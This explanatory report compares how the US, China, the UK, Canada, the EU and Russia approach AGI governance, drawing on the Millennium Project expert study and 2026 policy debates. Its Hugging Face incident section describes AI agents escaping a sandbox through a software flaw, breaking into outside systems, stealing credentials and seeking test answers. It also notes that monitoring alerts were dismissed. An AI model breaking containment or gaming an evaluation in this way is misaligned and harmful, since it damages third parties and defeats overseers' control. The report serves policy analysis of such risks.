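# How Experts and Governments in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia Differ on Governing AGI

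## What AGI governance means and where the six jurisdictions start

The governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers the laws, institutions, company promises and international agreements that people use to try to steer AI systems that could match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. It is an international matter because a model trained in one country can do good or harm in any other. In 2023 the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, collected the views of 55 AGI experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. These six jurisdictions differ greatly in what their companies can build and what their laws require.

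### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) sorts AI into three classes. Narrow AI has limited purposes, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. AGI is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, act autonomously, and handle new and complex problems about as well as people or better. Superintelligence is an AGI that has become independent of humans. It develops its own goals without human understanding or control, and its intelligence keeps growing beyond that of humanity as a whole.

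The Millennium Project's definition of superintelligence is unusual because it excludes any system that people still control, however capable. Preventing superintelligence in this sense is much the same as preventing loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system). Most writers use the word for AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, whether or not people control it. In that sense, a company or a state could own a superintelligence and use it against everyone else, so who controls it becomes as pressing a question as whether anyone can.

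AGI has no settled meaning either. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck's report on an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, describes it as a model that equals or beats human experts across a broad range of tasks and can improve itself. Matching experts is a higher bar than matching humans in general, and this definition leaves out autonomy. Participants at the conference complained that definitions were vague and that the criteria for AGI kept changing. Governments have added their own definitions, which also differ.

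The 2023 scheme is also out of date. It classed the AI of its day as narrow, but the strongest systems of autumn 2026 write software, run scientific workflows and answer research-level physics questions. "Narrow" describes these systems poorly, though many people would refuse to call them AGI. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are usually called "frontier models", and most actual rules concern them, whatever the rule-makers believe about AGI.

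### The instruments of governance

Voluntary commitments are public promises that no court enforces, such as a developer's promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a system. In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether a developer's models and procedures meet a stated standard. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority, usually within a fixed time, that something has gone wrong. A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it is worth little without verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

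The EU's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of models above the threshold must assess risks and report incidents. Legislators like the threshold because a regulator can estimate compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But training compute is an increasingly rough guide to ability, because models now also gain from the computing they use while answering. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with the same training, at 35 points on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, at ten times the cost per task.

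Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain opened the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Their staff might ask a model to find flaws in software or help with dangerous biology, try to get round its safeguards, and check whether it keeps within the limits of its task. They share the results with the developer and their own government, ideally before release. The institutes generally depend on developers' cooperation for access, and a bad result does not in itself stop a launch. Companies do see some value in taking part. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in autumn 2026, it promoted its work with the US government on screening and pre-release testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

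### The Hugging Face incident

Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring several of its models' skill at offensive hacking. To see their full ability, it had switched off some of the filters that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only opening to the outside was a utility for installing software packages.

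Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reconstructs what happened next. The agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) found a previously unknown flaw in the utility and used it to break out. They moved between internal OpenAI machines until they reached one connected to the internet. They had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, probably held the solutions to the test. They got in using a malicious dataset that ran their code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. They then took control of the underlying server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

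Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's announcement. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service, which OpenAI has not named.

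OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI believes that the models involved fixated on a narrow testing goal and that nobody instructed them to attack anyone. The incident is a problem for much existing thinking about regulation, because a rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not have covered the model chiefly responsible.

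### Expert opinion, official position and law

The aftermath in the United States shows why speaking of "the American position" can be misleading. Within one country, experts' views, government statements and legal requirements can differ considerably.

Before the end of July, the commentator Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that companies' voluntary risk management had shown its limits and that Congress should set enforceable standards. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where he argued that developers should be liable for damage: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs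 Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the senators split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Hawley does not speak for the White House, and neither his opinion nor Branch's binds OpenAI.

Existing law does bind it. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no money, only an order barring the company and its agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but acknowledges that the breach was serious. In Britain and the EU, data protection law covers some of the same conduct without mentioning AI agents. According to Mondaq, a company has the same duty to report a personal data breach whether or not a human carried out the attack. It is much less clear who is responsible for the agents'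 acts under computer misuse law.

### What each of the six can build

A government's options depend partly on whether frontier developers work under its jurisdiction and whether they can get the chips to train their models. One public measure of the models is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. Version 5, launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained files for anyone to run) trailed the overall leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. The version 5 figure is for a Chinese model whose developer had yet to release the files.

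The scores below therefore all come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as it stood on 24 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* gives the version then in use as 5.0.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also gives the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65.

| Jurisdiction | Leading developers | Best model and score (Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1, 24 November 2026) | Access to advanced AI chips | Main AI law or policy |
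|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic): 65 | Best of the six; home of Nvidia, the dominant designer | No general federal AI law as of October 2026; state laws such as California's SB 53 (2025) |
| China | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI): 46 | US export controls limit purchases; Chinese chips fill part of the gap | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
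| European Union | Mistral AI | At least 5: Mistral Medium 3.5 (the newer Mistral Large 4 not counted) | Buys leading US-designed chips | AI Act (2024) |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (US-owned) | No British-owned developer among those named | Buys leading US-designed chips | No frontier AI law; existing regulators and the AI Security Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ (Cohere): 6 | Buys leading US-designed chips | Voluntary code on generative AI (2023); a general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
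| Russia | Sber, Yandex | No Russian developer among those named | Western sanctions and export controls since 2022 | National AI strategy to 2030 (2019, revised 2024) |

The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. One puts it at 19 points, but the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put it at 2.7% in March and judged that the gap had "effectively closed". The two figures come from different measures taken eight months apart, so neither refutes the other, but an official can cite whichever suits the argument. A single total also hides some strengths of the Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the launch of version 5 it had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests, and on the November leaderboard it cost $3.68 per task, against $26.54 for the leader. How widely a country uses AI matters too.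 Panellists whom Henry and Shattuck report on thought the country that uses AI most widely would probably win the contest, and they placed China ahead in this respect.

The European figure is a minimum, and the true figure is surely higher. Mistral launched a much larger model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.9% on AutomationBench. If those tests used the same set-up as the index, these two results alone would contribute about 7 points. Europe would still be far behind, since the best scores on the two tests when version 5 launched were 67% and 78%.

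Britain's row depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. The company began independently in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is American. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on version 5 when it came out, a point above Claude Opus 5.5. The United Kingdom ranks second only to the United States if that model counts as British, but has no frontier developer if models are counted by ownership. British law applies to DeepMind's staff and offices in London, but its owner in California has the final say over what it builds and where it sells.

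Reliance on foreign chips further complicates the idea of national capacity. Mistral trained its new model entirely in European data centres, which it presents as a matter of sovereignty, but it filled them with 3,800 American-designed Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. The United States also depends on chips made abroad. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan.

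## What 55 AGI experts said, sorted by country

The Millennium Project's steering committee read articles, conference papers and websites, then drew up the 22 questions and the list of 55 people with which the study began. The questions range from how AGI might come about to whether it should have rights, and four deal most directly with relations between states. Question 7 covers how to build international agreements while nations and companies are racing for leadership. Question 8 covers the options for governing the emergence of AGI, question 15 the enforcement powers a UN convention would need, and question 21 how agreements could keep an arms race from ending in war.

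The Millennium Project interviewed some people, received written replies from others, and took the views of the rest from statements they had already made online. Respondents chose which questions to answer. The quotes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, come from YouTube and the company's blog, and one line from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from Twitter. People quoted from online statements may never have seen the questions, so the lack of an answer to question 15 doesn't mean that they had no opinion on enforcement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is on the project's list but has no answer under any question. Two questions include answers from ChatGPT, which is not on the list.

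### Where the 55 come from

The published answers are grouped by question, so comparing countries requires a new count. The table below sorts the experts by the affiliation the Millennium Project lists for each person. The right-hand columns show how many people from each place answered the four questions about states.

| Place | People | Examples | Q7 | Q8 | Q15 | Q21 | At least one of the four |
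|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | Altman, Musk, Gates, Russell, Marcus, Kelley | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | Hassabis, Legg, Bostrom, Tallinn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 6 | Yang (Alibaba), Liu (Tongji University), Chen (Zhongnong Net) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 3 | Bengio, Hinton, Schroeder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Russia | 2 | Both anonymous | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
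| European Union | 1 | Del Ser (Tecnalia, Spain) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | UN (2), OECD (1), Israel (2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 55 | | 15 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 25 |

Several of these placements are debatable. The list describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, only as retired from Google. He counts as Canadian here because he made his career in Toronto, but classifying him strictly by employer would make him the 33rd American. The list gives Jaan Tallinn's affiliations as a Cambridge research centre and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later web summary of the whole study, puts him under Estonia, which would double the EU's total. The same summary puts Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, under the United Kingdom. Counting DeepMind as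 American would remove Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg from the British total.

None of this changes the overall picture much. Americans make up 58% of the list, and the EU's 27 countries have one or two people between them.

The right-hand columns are a bigger problem, because 30 of the 55 experts have no answer to any of the four questions, including 22 of the Americans and all six people counted as British. The later book's publisher advertises the views of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, but none of the three has an answer in these columns. The comparison is effectively between ten Americans, five Chinese and a handful of others.

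Three of the six Chinese respondents, both Russians and a retired OECD official withheld their names, while every American, British and Canadian respondent is named. Anonymous people may speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether the person at the Russian Academy of Science is a senior adviser or a junior researcher, or whether either Russian was repeating an employer's position.

### Whether rivals can cooperate

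Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher in Montréal, thought China would be willing to negotiate. He noted that China had moved fastest on regulation, though not for the same reasons as the democracies, and that authoritarian and democratic governments alike fear losing control. He said the nuclear powers signed treaties during the Cold War because each side saw that it might lose more by staying out.

The argument has some merit, but it uses "losing control" in two senses. A government that regulates chatbots because it fears losing control of public opinion does not necessarily fear losing control of a machine. Rules made to keep control of public opinion could fail to restrict a dangerous training run. Bengio partly concedes this when he says that the motives differ.

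Russell argued that there is no reason to race, because the risks are global and winning brings no benefit unless safety is assured everywhere. The retired OECD official explained why governments might not accept this. Nobody knows how large the risk is, the rival powers distrust each other, and whoever first built a controllable superintelligence could expect an enormous reward, though the official doubted that anyone could build one. The official therefore wanted a shared body of evidence on the risk first, then agreement in stages, beginning with American domestic law, followed by an agreement between the United States and China, and later including other countries as they develop advanced AI.

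The two Russian respondents disagreed about whether global cooperation is possible. The one at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, wanted to move from competition to cooperation and cited space exploration, nuclear security and healthcare as fields where this had worked. The one at the Russian Academy of Science wrote that "no true serious global cooperation is possible." This respondent argued that countries form coalitions only to work against other countries, that the United States and China will do anything to lead, and that no treaty can stop a race because competing for resources is part of human nature.

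The appeal to biology is unconvincing, because people with the same nature have signed and kept many treaties. The Academy respondent made a better argument under question 9, on the risks of governance itself. A global regime could quietly protect whoever is ahead when it begins by raising barriers for everyone behind. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of human nature, and anyone can check a draft treaty for the problem by asking who would have to submit to inspection and who would keep the best chips. Every country that isn't in the lead has some reason to worry about this, even if it thinks the respondent is too gloomy about cooperation.

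Respondents outside Russia were also pessimistic about the race. Ben Goertzel, the American head of SingularityNET, a platform that links AI programs from many developers, expected governments to sign treaties and then break them. Javier Del Ser, the only respondent from an EU institution, expected the race to grow because he thought nations were not aware, at any higher level, of what AGI could do to society. The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder thought an arms race was unavoidable but hoped to steer it. He thought that not every AGI would have to behave well, as long as enough of them could work together to identify the bad ones.

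The Chinese respondents sounded more hopeful, or at least more willing to describe what an agreement would contain. One at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, wanted international regulators with the power to impose penalties, along with early warning systems and crisis procedures to stop disputes from escalating. A respondent at the research institute of JD.com, the online retailer, called common rules urgent and named Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and EU members as active in cooperation between governments. In answer to a different question, Shaoqun Chen, who runs a company in Shenzhen, called for an end to "Cold War-like" technology contests backed by governments. This criticism was probably aimed at the United States, and Chen, as a Chinese executive, had an obvious interest in making it.

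Britain is absent from these questions, but its experts did discuss restraint. Tallinn wanted a six-month pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He argued that even a failed attempt would be informative, because a refusal by the laboratories to cooperate would show everyone that stronger measures were necessary. He also favoured limiting the computation that a developer may use on a system nobody understands, because auditors can measure computation, though he expected heated debates about where to set the limit. Under another question, Gates gave the standard American objection to pausing, which is that if the "good guys" stop and nobody else does, they only hurt themselves. The two men were not replying to each other, but Gates was assuming that others would not stop, which Tallinn's pause would have tested.

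### Who should make the rules

Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute proposed international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and monitors for weapons. These bodies would share information, settle disputes and enforce agreements between nations and companies. Yang wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise such a body to regulate the use of AGI in weapons, and wanted multinational companies to commit to defensive work only. Yang also asked for measures to close the "AGI divide", arguing that developed countries may have an edge in building AGI but emerging economies have their own resources and perspectives to contribute.

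That request is largely missing from the American answers to the same questions. The main exception is Goertzel, who thought the best protection against war would be to move wealth from rich countries to poor ones as quickly as possible, because he expected AGI to take most jobs and cause the worst chaos where people had no other income.

Not all Chinese experts agreed with Yang. The respondent from the China Information Technology Hundred People Association said that governments control most nuclear technology, whereas companies such as Microsoft and Google hold most of the stake in AI. The respondent concluded that these companies should have rights equal to those of governments and international organisations. Answering a later question, the same person said that high-tech companies should develop first and that governance should step in when misuse leads to serious consequences.

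This is a very hands-off position that many American executives would support. It also has a practical problem, because a company with the rights of a government would help decide who inspects it. Irakli Beridze, who heads a UN centre on AI and crime, favoured a role for companies in negotiations, which is much less than equal rights afterwards. He noted that chemical companies helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and thought AGI companies should do the same for an AGI agreement.

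Chen suggested recognising high-tech non-profits as stakeholders and gave OpenAI as an example of an organisation with some non-profit features. Chen doubted that any treaty could stop a few firms from monopolising the technology, and left that task to governments, through promoting competition at home. The JD.com respondent said little about treaties in answer to question 8 and instead described layers of domestic control, from self-restraint within firms to industry coordination to law.

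The Americans disagreed even more widely. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, also wanted a global agency modelled on the IAEA. He thought the worst outcome, for companies as well as for the world, would be 193 jurisdictions each requiring its own version of a model, when most governments lack the expertise to judge one. Russell called something like the IAEA "a start". He thought governments would eventually have to regulate computer hardware so that it runs only certifiably safe code. A developer would then have to show that a program was safe before any compliant machine would run it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as proof, and Russell said elsewhere that such proofs might be too difficult for many kinds of AI. In that case, he would allow only the kinds for which proofs are possible.

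David Kelley, of AGI Lab, wanted to prevent and remove "all regulation of any sort". Asked how international agreements could stop an arms race, he answered, "By not existing." This is not entirely consistent with his answer to question 3, where he wanted international cooperation on AGI, but only among free countries with Western models of ethics and government. Goertzel thought agreements not to use AI for killing or spying were worth having even if states often broke them, but expected voluntary agreements among companies and laboratories to adapt faster. Two more Americans, Stephen Wolfram and Gabriel Mukobi, recommended the example of the Manhattan Project, which is a strange model for international governance because it was a secret wartime programme to build a bomb. Wolfram also mentioned the later nuclear agreements.

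Bengio asked for binding national and international rules, independent audits, and bans on systems with unacceptable risks, much as governments treat medicines and nuclear power. He also wanted some AGI research to take place in secure laboratories overseen by several nations. The participating states would then have their own research programme, in addition to inspecting other developers.

Del Ser regarded the EU's AI Act, which was still in draft when he answered, as a model for governing current AI, along with national supervisory centres. He said neither would be enough for AGI, but together they could grow into a federated system. His main demand was that negotiations and the resulting agreements stay adaptable, with experts involved from the beginning to judge which proposals would soon be obsolete. This is sensible advice for a technology that changes every few months, but it is hard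 to reconcile with the wish for treaties that others can trust, because a party could use easy revisions to escape its obligations.

### What enforcement would take

Only seven people answered question 15, and their proposals had little in common. Yang listed ordinary regulatory tools: audit standards, certificates, inspections, fines and sanctions. The respondent at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations would rely on international criminal law and Interpol, with technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Del Ser wanted worldwide certification and a way to hold each system's owner accountable in any country where people use it. Beridze considered trust most important and said any realistic convention would need a verification mechanism.

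Schroeder gave up on controlling software but thought legislators might be able to control hardware. He suggested they could require every AI machine in participating countries to contain a chip with unalterable instructions that add approved goals to those its programmer had chosen. Russell's proposal uses hardware to refuse unsafe programs, whereas Schroeder's would let the program run and try to change its goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably. One advantage of both proposals over Interpol is that they would act before harm occurs.

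The retired OECD official and Goertzel agreed on how much force it would take to really control AGI, but drew opposite conclusions. The official thought that even one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause extinction, so the international community must have the right to invade a country and replace its leadership if necessary. Goertzel thought global control would need "1984-style fascist enforcement", because AGI runs on ordinary computers and would need fewer of them as it improved. He took this as a reason not to try. They disagree about the size of the danger, and each conclusion follows reasonably well from the estimate of that danger.

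Goertzel, the only American to answer this question, considered enforcement impossible without fascism. One answer is too few to show what American experts in general think.

### The Real-Time Delphi of late 2023

The study's second phase put the ideas to a larger panel in a Real-Time Delphi, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results. A Delphi survey collects experts' judgements, shows them what the others think and lets them reconsider. The traditional version uses a series of questionnaires, each built on the results of the one before. The real-time version uses a single online questionnaire, and participants can return as often as they like before the deadline to read others' comments and edit their own answers. Good arguments can spread through the panel this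 way, but the final ratings are not independent opinions.

338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. They included futurists, diplomats, lawyers and ethicists as well as AI researchers. According to the published figures, 39% of participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. The list of names includes 38 people in the United States, 17 in China, seven in Britain, three in Canada, one in Russia and about 70 in the EU. The Millennium Project recruited largely through its own national branches, which probably explains why Bulgaria, with a dozen participants, had more than Britain. Russell, Schroeder and Mukobi were among those who took part in both phases.

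The panel rated how effective five models of global governance would be. The approval figures below are as published, and the figures for low ratings come from the published counts.

| Model | Rated high or very high | Rated low or very low | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, working with narrow AI systems that carry out specific governance tasks | 51% | 20% | 179 |
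| A UN AGI agency in the lead, with some functions left to existing international agencies | 47% | 24% | 184 |
| AGI that emerges from many developers' interactions and that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision, with equal access for all parties to a treaty | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

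Ninety of the 179 people who rated the most popular model, or 50.3%, thought it would be highly effective. The published 51% comes from adding two figures that had already been rounded. The least popular model scored only ten points lower. Participants did not have to choose between models, and many presumably gave high marks to both a UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns, though the two would be hard to combine.

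The models differ more in their low ratings. About a quarter of raters or fewer gave low ratings to four of the models, but more than a third did so for internationally supervised chips. Of all the models, that one would require the most from countries that already have the hardware. One participant objected that anyone with a good gaming computer could already develop AI systems, and another that commercial developers would lose their profits and governments their advantage. The second objection is much harder to answer than the first, which was weak even in 2023 if the aim is to control the most capable AI systems, because training those takes far more than a gaming computer.

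Two of the five models also had connections to people who worked on the study. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, had suggested in earlier work that a "TransInstitution" (his term for a body that combines governments, companies and others) could be the most effective arrangement, though among the hardest to set up. The questionnaire used SingularityNET, Goertzel's platform, as its example of ownerless AGI, and one member of the study's team worked there as an editor. Neither fact shows that anyone biased the results, but the five models were not a neutral selection from the available options.

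Participants also scored 41 possible requirements for AGI and its governance out of ten. Three-quarters gave a nine or ten to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, and 74% did so for a rule that it must identify itself as AI. Two-thirds gave a nine or ten to the ability to deter dangerous arms races, but far fewer rated the means of stopping one that highly. Only 38% did so for power to intercept the chip sales and electricity of serious repeat offenders, and 40% for a UN agency's right to inspect AGI code at random. Just 28% gave a nine or ten to learning from how existing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance, which Beridze had recommended in the first phase.

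### The scenarios, the book and the regions

In the third phase, five authors, including Glenn and Goertzel, each wrote a scenario of AGI governance up to 2035, with outcomes ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project describes the scenarios as in peer review. They are stories about how events might turn out, so they add no new opinions from the six jurisdictions. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), a book with the same title as the web summary, combines the first two phases with recommendations, including some on how to structure and manage a UN AGI agency.

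The wording of the questions affects how well the answers describe regions. Question 15 assumes there will be a UN convention and covers only the powers it would need, and much of the Delphi assumes a UN agency that certifies national licences. Kelley said the whole idea was misguided, but others who thought so probably skipped the question. The five Chinese experts who answered at least one of the four questions about states were mostly friendlier to international bodies than the ten Americans. That might reflect a real difference between the countries, or which Chinese experts were willing to answer a Washington think tank's questions about the UN.

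The study is more reliable as evidence that a view exists than as evidence of how common it is. An Alibaba researcher and a Berkeley professor both wanted something like the IAEA, so the idea has support on both sides. The two Russians' answers show that not all Russian experts reject cooperation, but they don't show which of the two is typical. Later surveys with larger samples are a better guide to how common each view is.

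The second phase could have allowed a better comparison between countries, since it had 17 participants in China and 38 in the United States. But the Millennium Project published ratings only for the panel as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether participants in China rated the supervised chips higher than those in the United States did. Even in a full breakdown by country, Russia's ratings would come from one futurist in Moscow.

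## The United States: keeping the lead, and who should set limits

American experts already disagreed in the Millennium Project's 2023 interviews, where one wanted an agency modelled on the IAEA and another wanted no regulation. By autumn 2026 there were four main camps. The Trump administration puts staying ahead of China first and opposes rules that would slow developers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want the leading companies to slow down together without losing the American lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and the physicist Max Tegmark want nobody to build superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI.

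### Keeping the lead

President Trump believes someone will build the most powerful AI whatever the United States does. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS in November, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. If he is right, a rule that slows American developers makes China more likely to build the first dangerous system, rather than preventing one. Beijing would then get the military and economic benefits, along with more say over how everyone else uses AI. A supporter could add that legislators know little about systems that don't exist yet, so rules written now may burden developers heavily without preventing any harm.

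One objection is that a lead over China doesn't help if developers can't control their own models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and the US lead did not prevent the break-in. Trump answers that people exaggerate the danger and that the government can manage it through the Justice Department. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump told CBS he had advised the head of one large AI company to be ready to go to prison. Such a threat might make executives more careful, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done.

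Trump also said in the interview that China has no guardrails. This is wrong: China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The error affects his argument because he assumes that American rules would hold back only the United States.

The administration is less hands-off than it sounds, because it opposes general rules in practice but has kept the power to intervene case by case. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that officials had spent two months restricting some frontier systems and selectively releasing others, with few rules or explanations. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. A developer might reasonably prefer a statute, which it could read in advance.

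### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures when The Decoder covered it in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for a pause.

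The request is modest because the signatories think no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, which keep advancing the technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the aim as creating "option value". Governments would now prepare ways to verify a slowdown, so that they could choose one later if they needed it.

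Some signatories went further than the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown as a matter of survival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more tentative in July, saying the industry "may have to" pace development so that society could adapt. OpenAI's statement on the letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

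By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that point had come. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

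He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models and report incidents. Some banks already have embedded supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify it.

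Embedded evaluators could have seen the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident and might have questioned the decision to continue the test. But OpenAI might not have listened, because a company that grants access voluntarily can ignore the evaluators' advice or withdraw their access.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow AI development made little sense because researchers had no good use for the extra time. Models at the time could barely deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling systems that can. He thinks current models provide very good evidence, and that an extra year or two of alignment work (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

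Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, since companies could still use those capabilities internally.

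Critics quickly questioned the motives behind the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A slowdown among today's leaders could also protect them from competitors. These are good reasons to have someone outside the companies check any agreement, which is the evaluators' role, but they do not show that the danger isn't real.

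Coordination is a harder problem. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some of what he wants would need government support. Plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to pace development. Amodei also wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps advanced chips away from it, which gives Beijing an obvious reason to refuse. The respondent at the Russian Academy of Science warned in 2023 that a global regime could protect whoever was ahead when it began. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* made much the same complaint about Amodei's essay. Amodei replies that a lead gives democracies room to slow down safely. That may persuade Washington, but Beijing would need some other reason to agree.

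Amodei's sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was mainly about law. He wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic says it must be near the front to draw other companies towards better standards, but he thinks this position also draws them into a faster race.

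### Halting superintelligence

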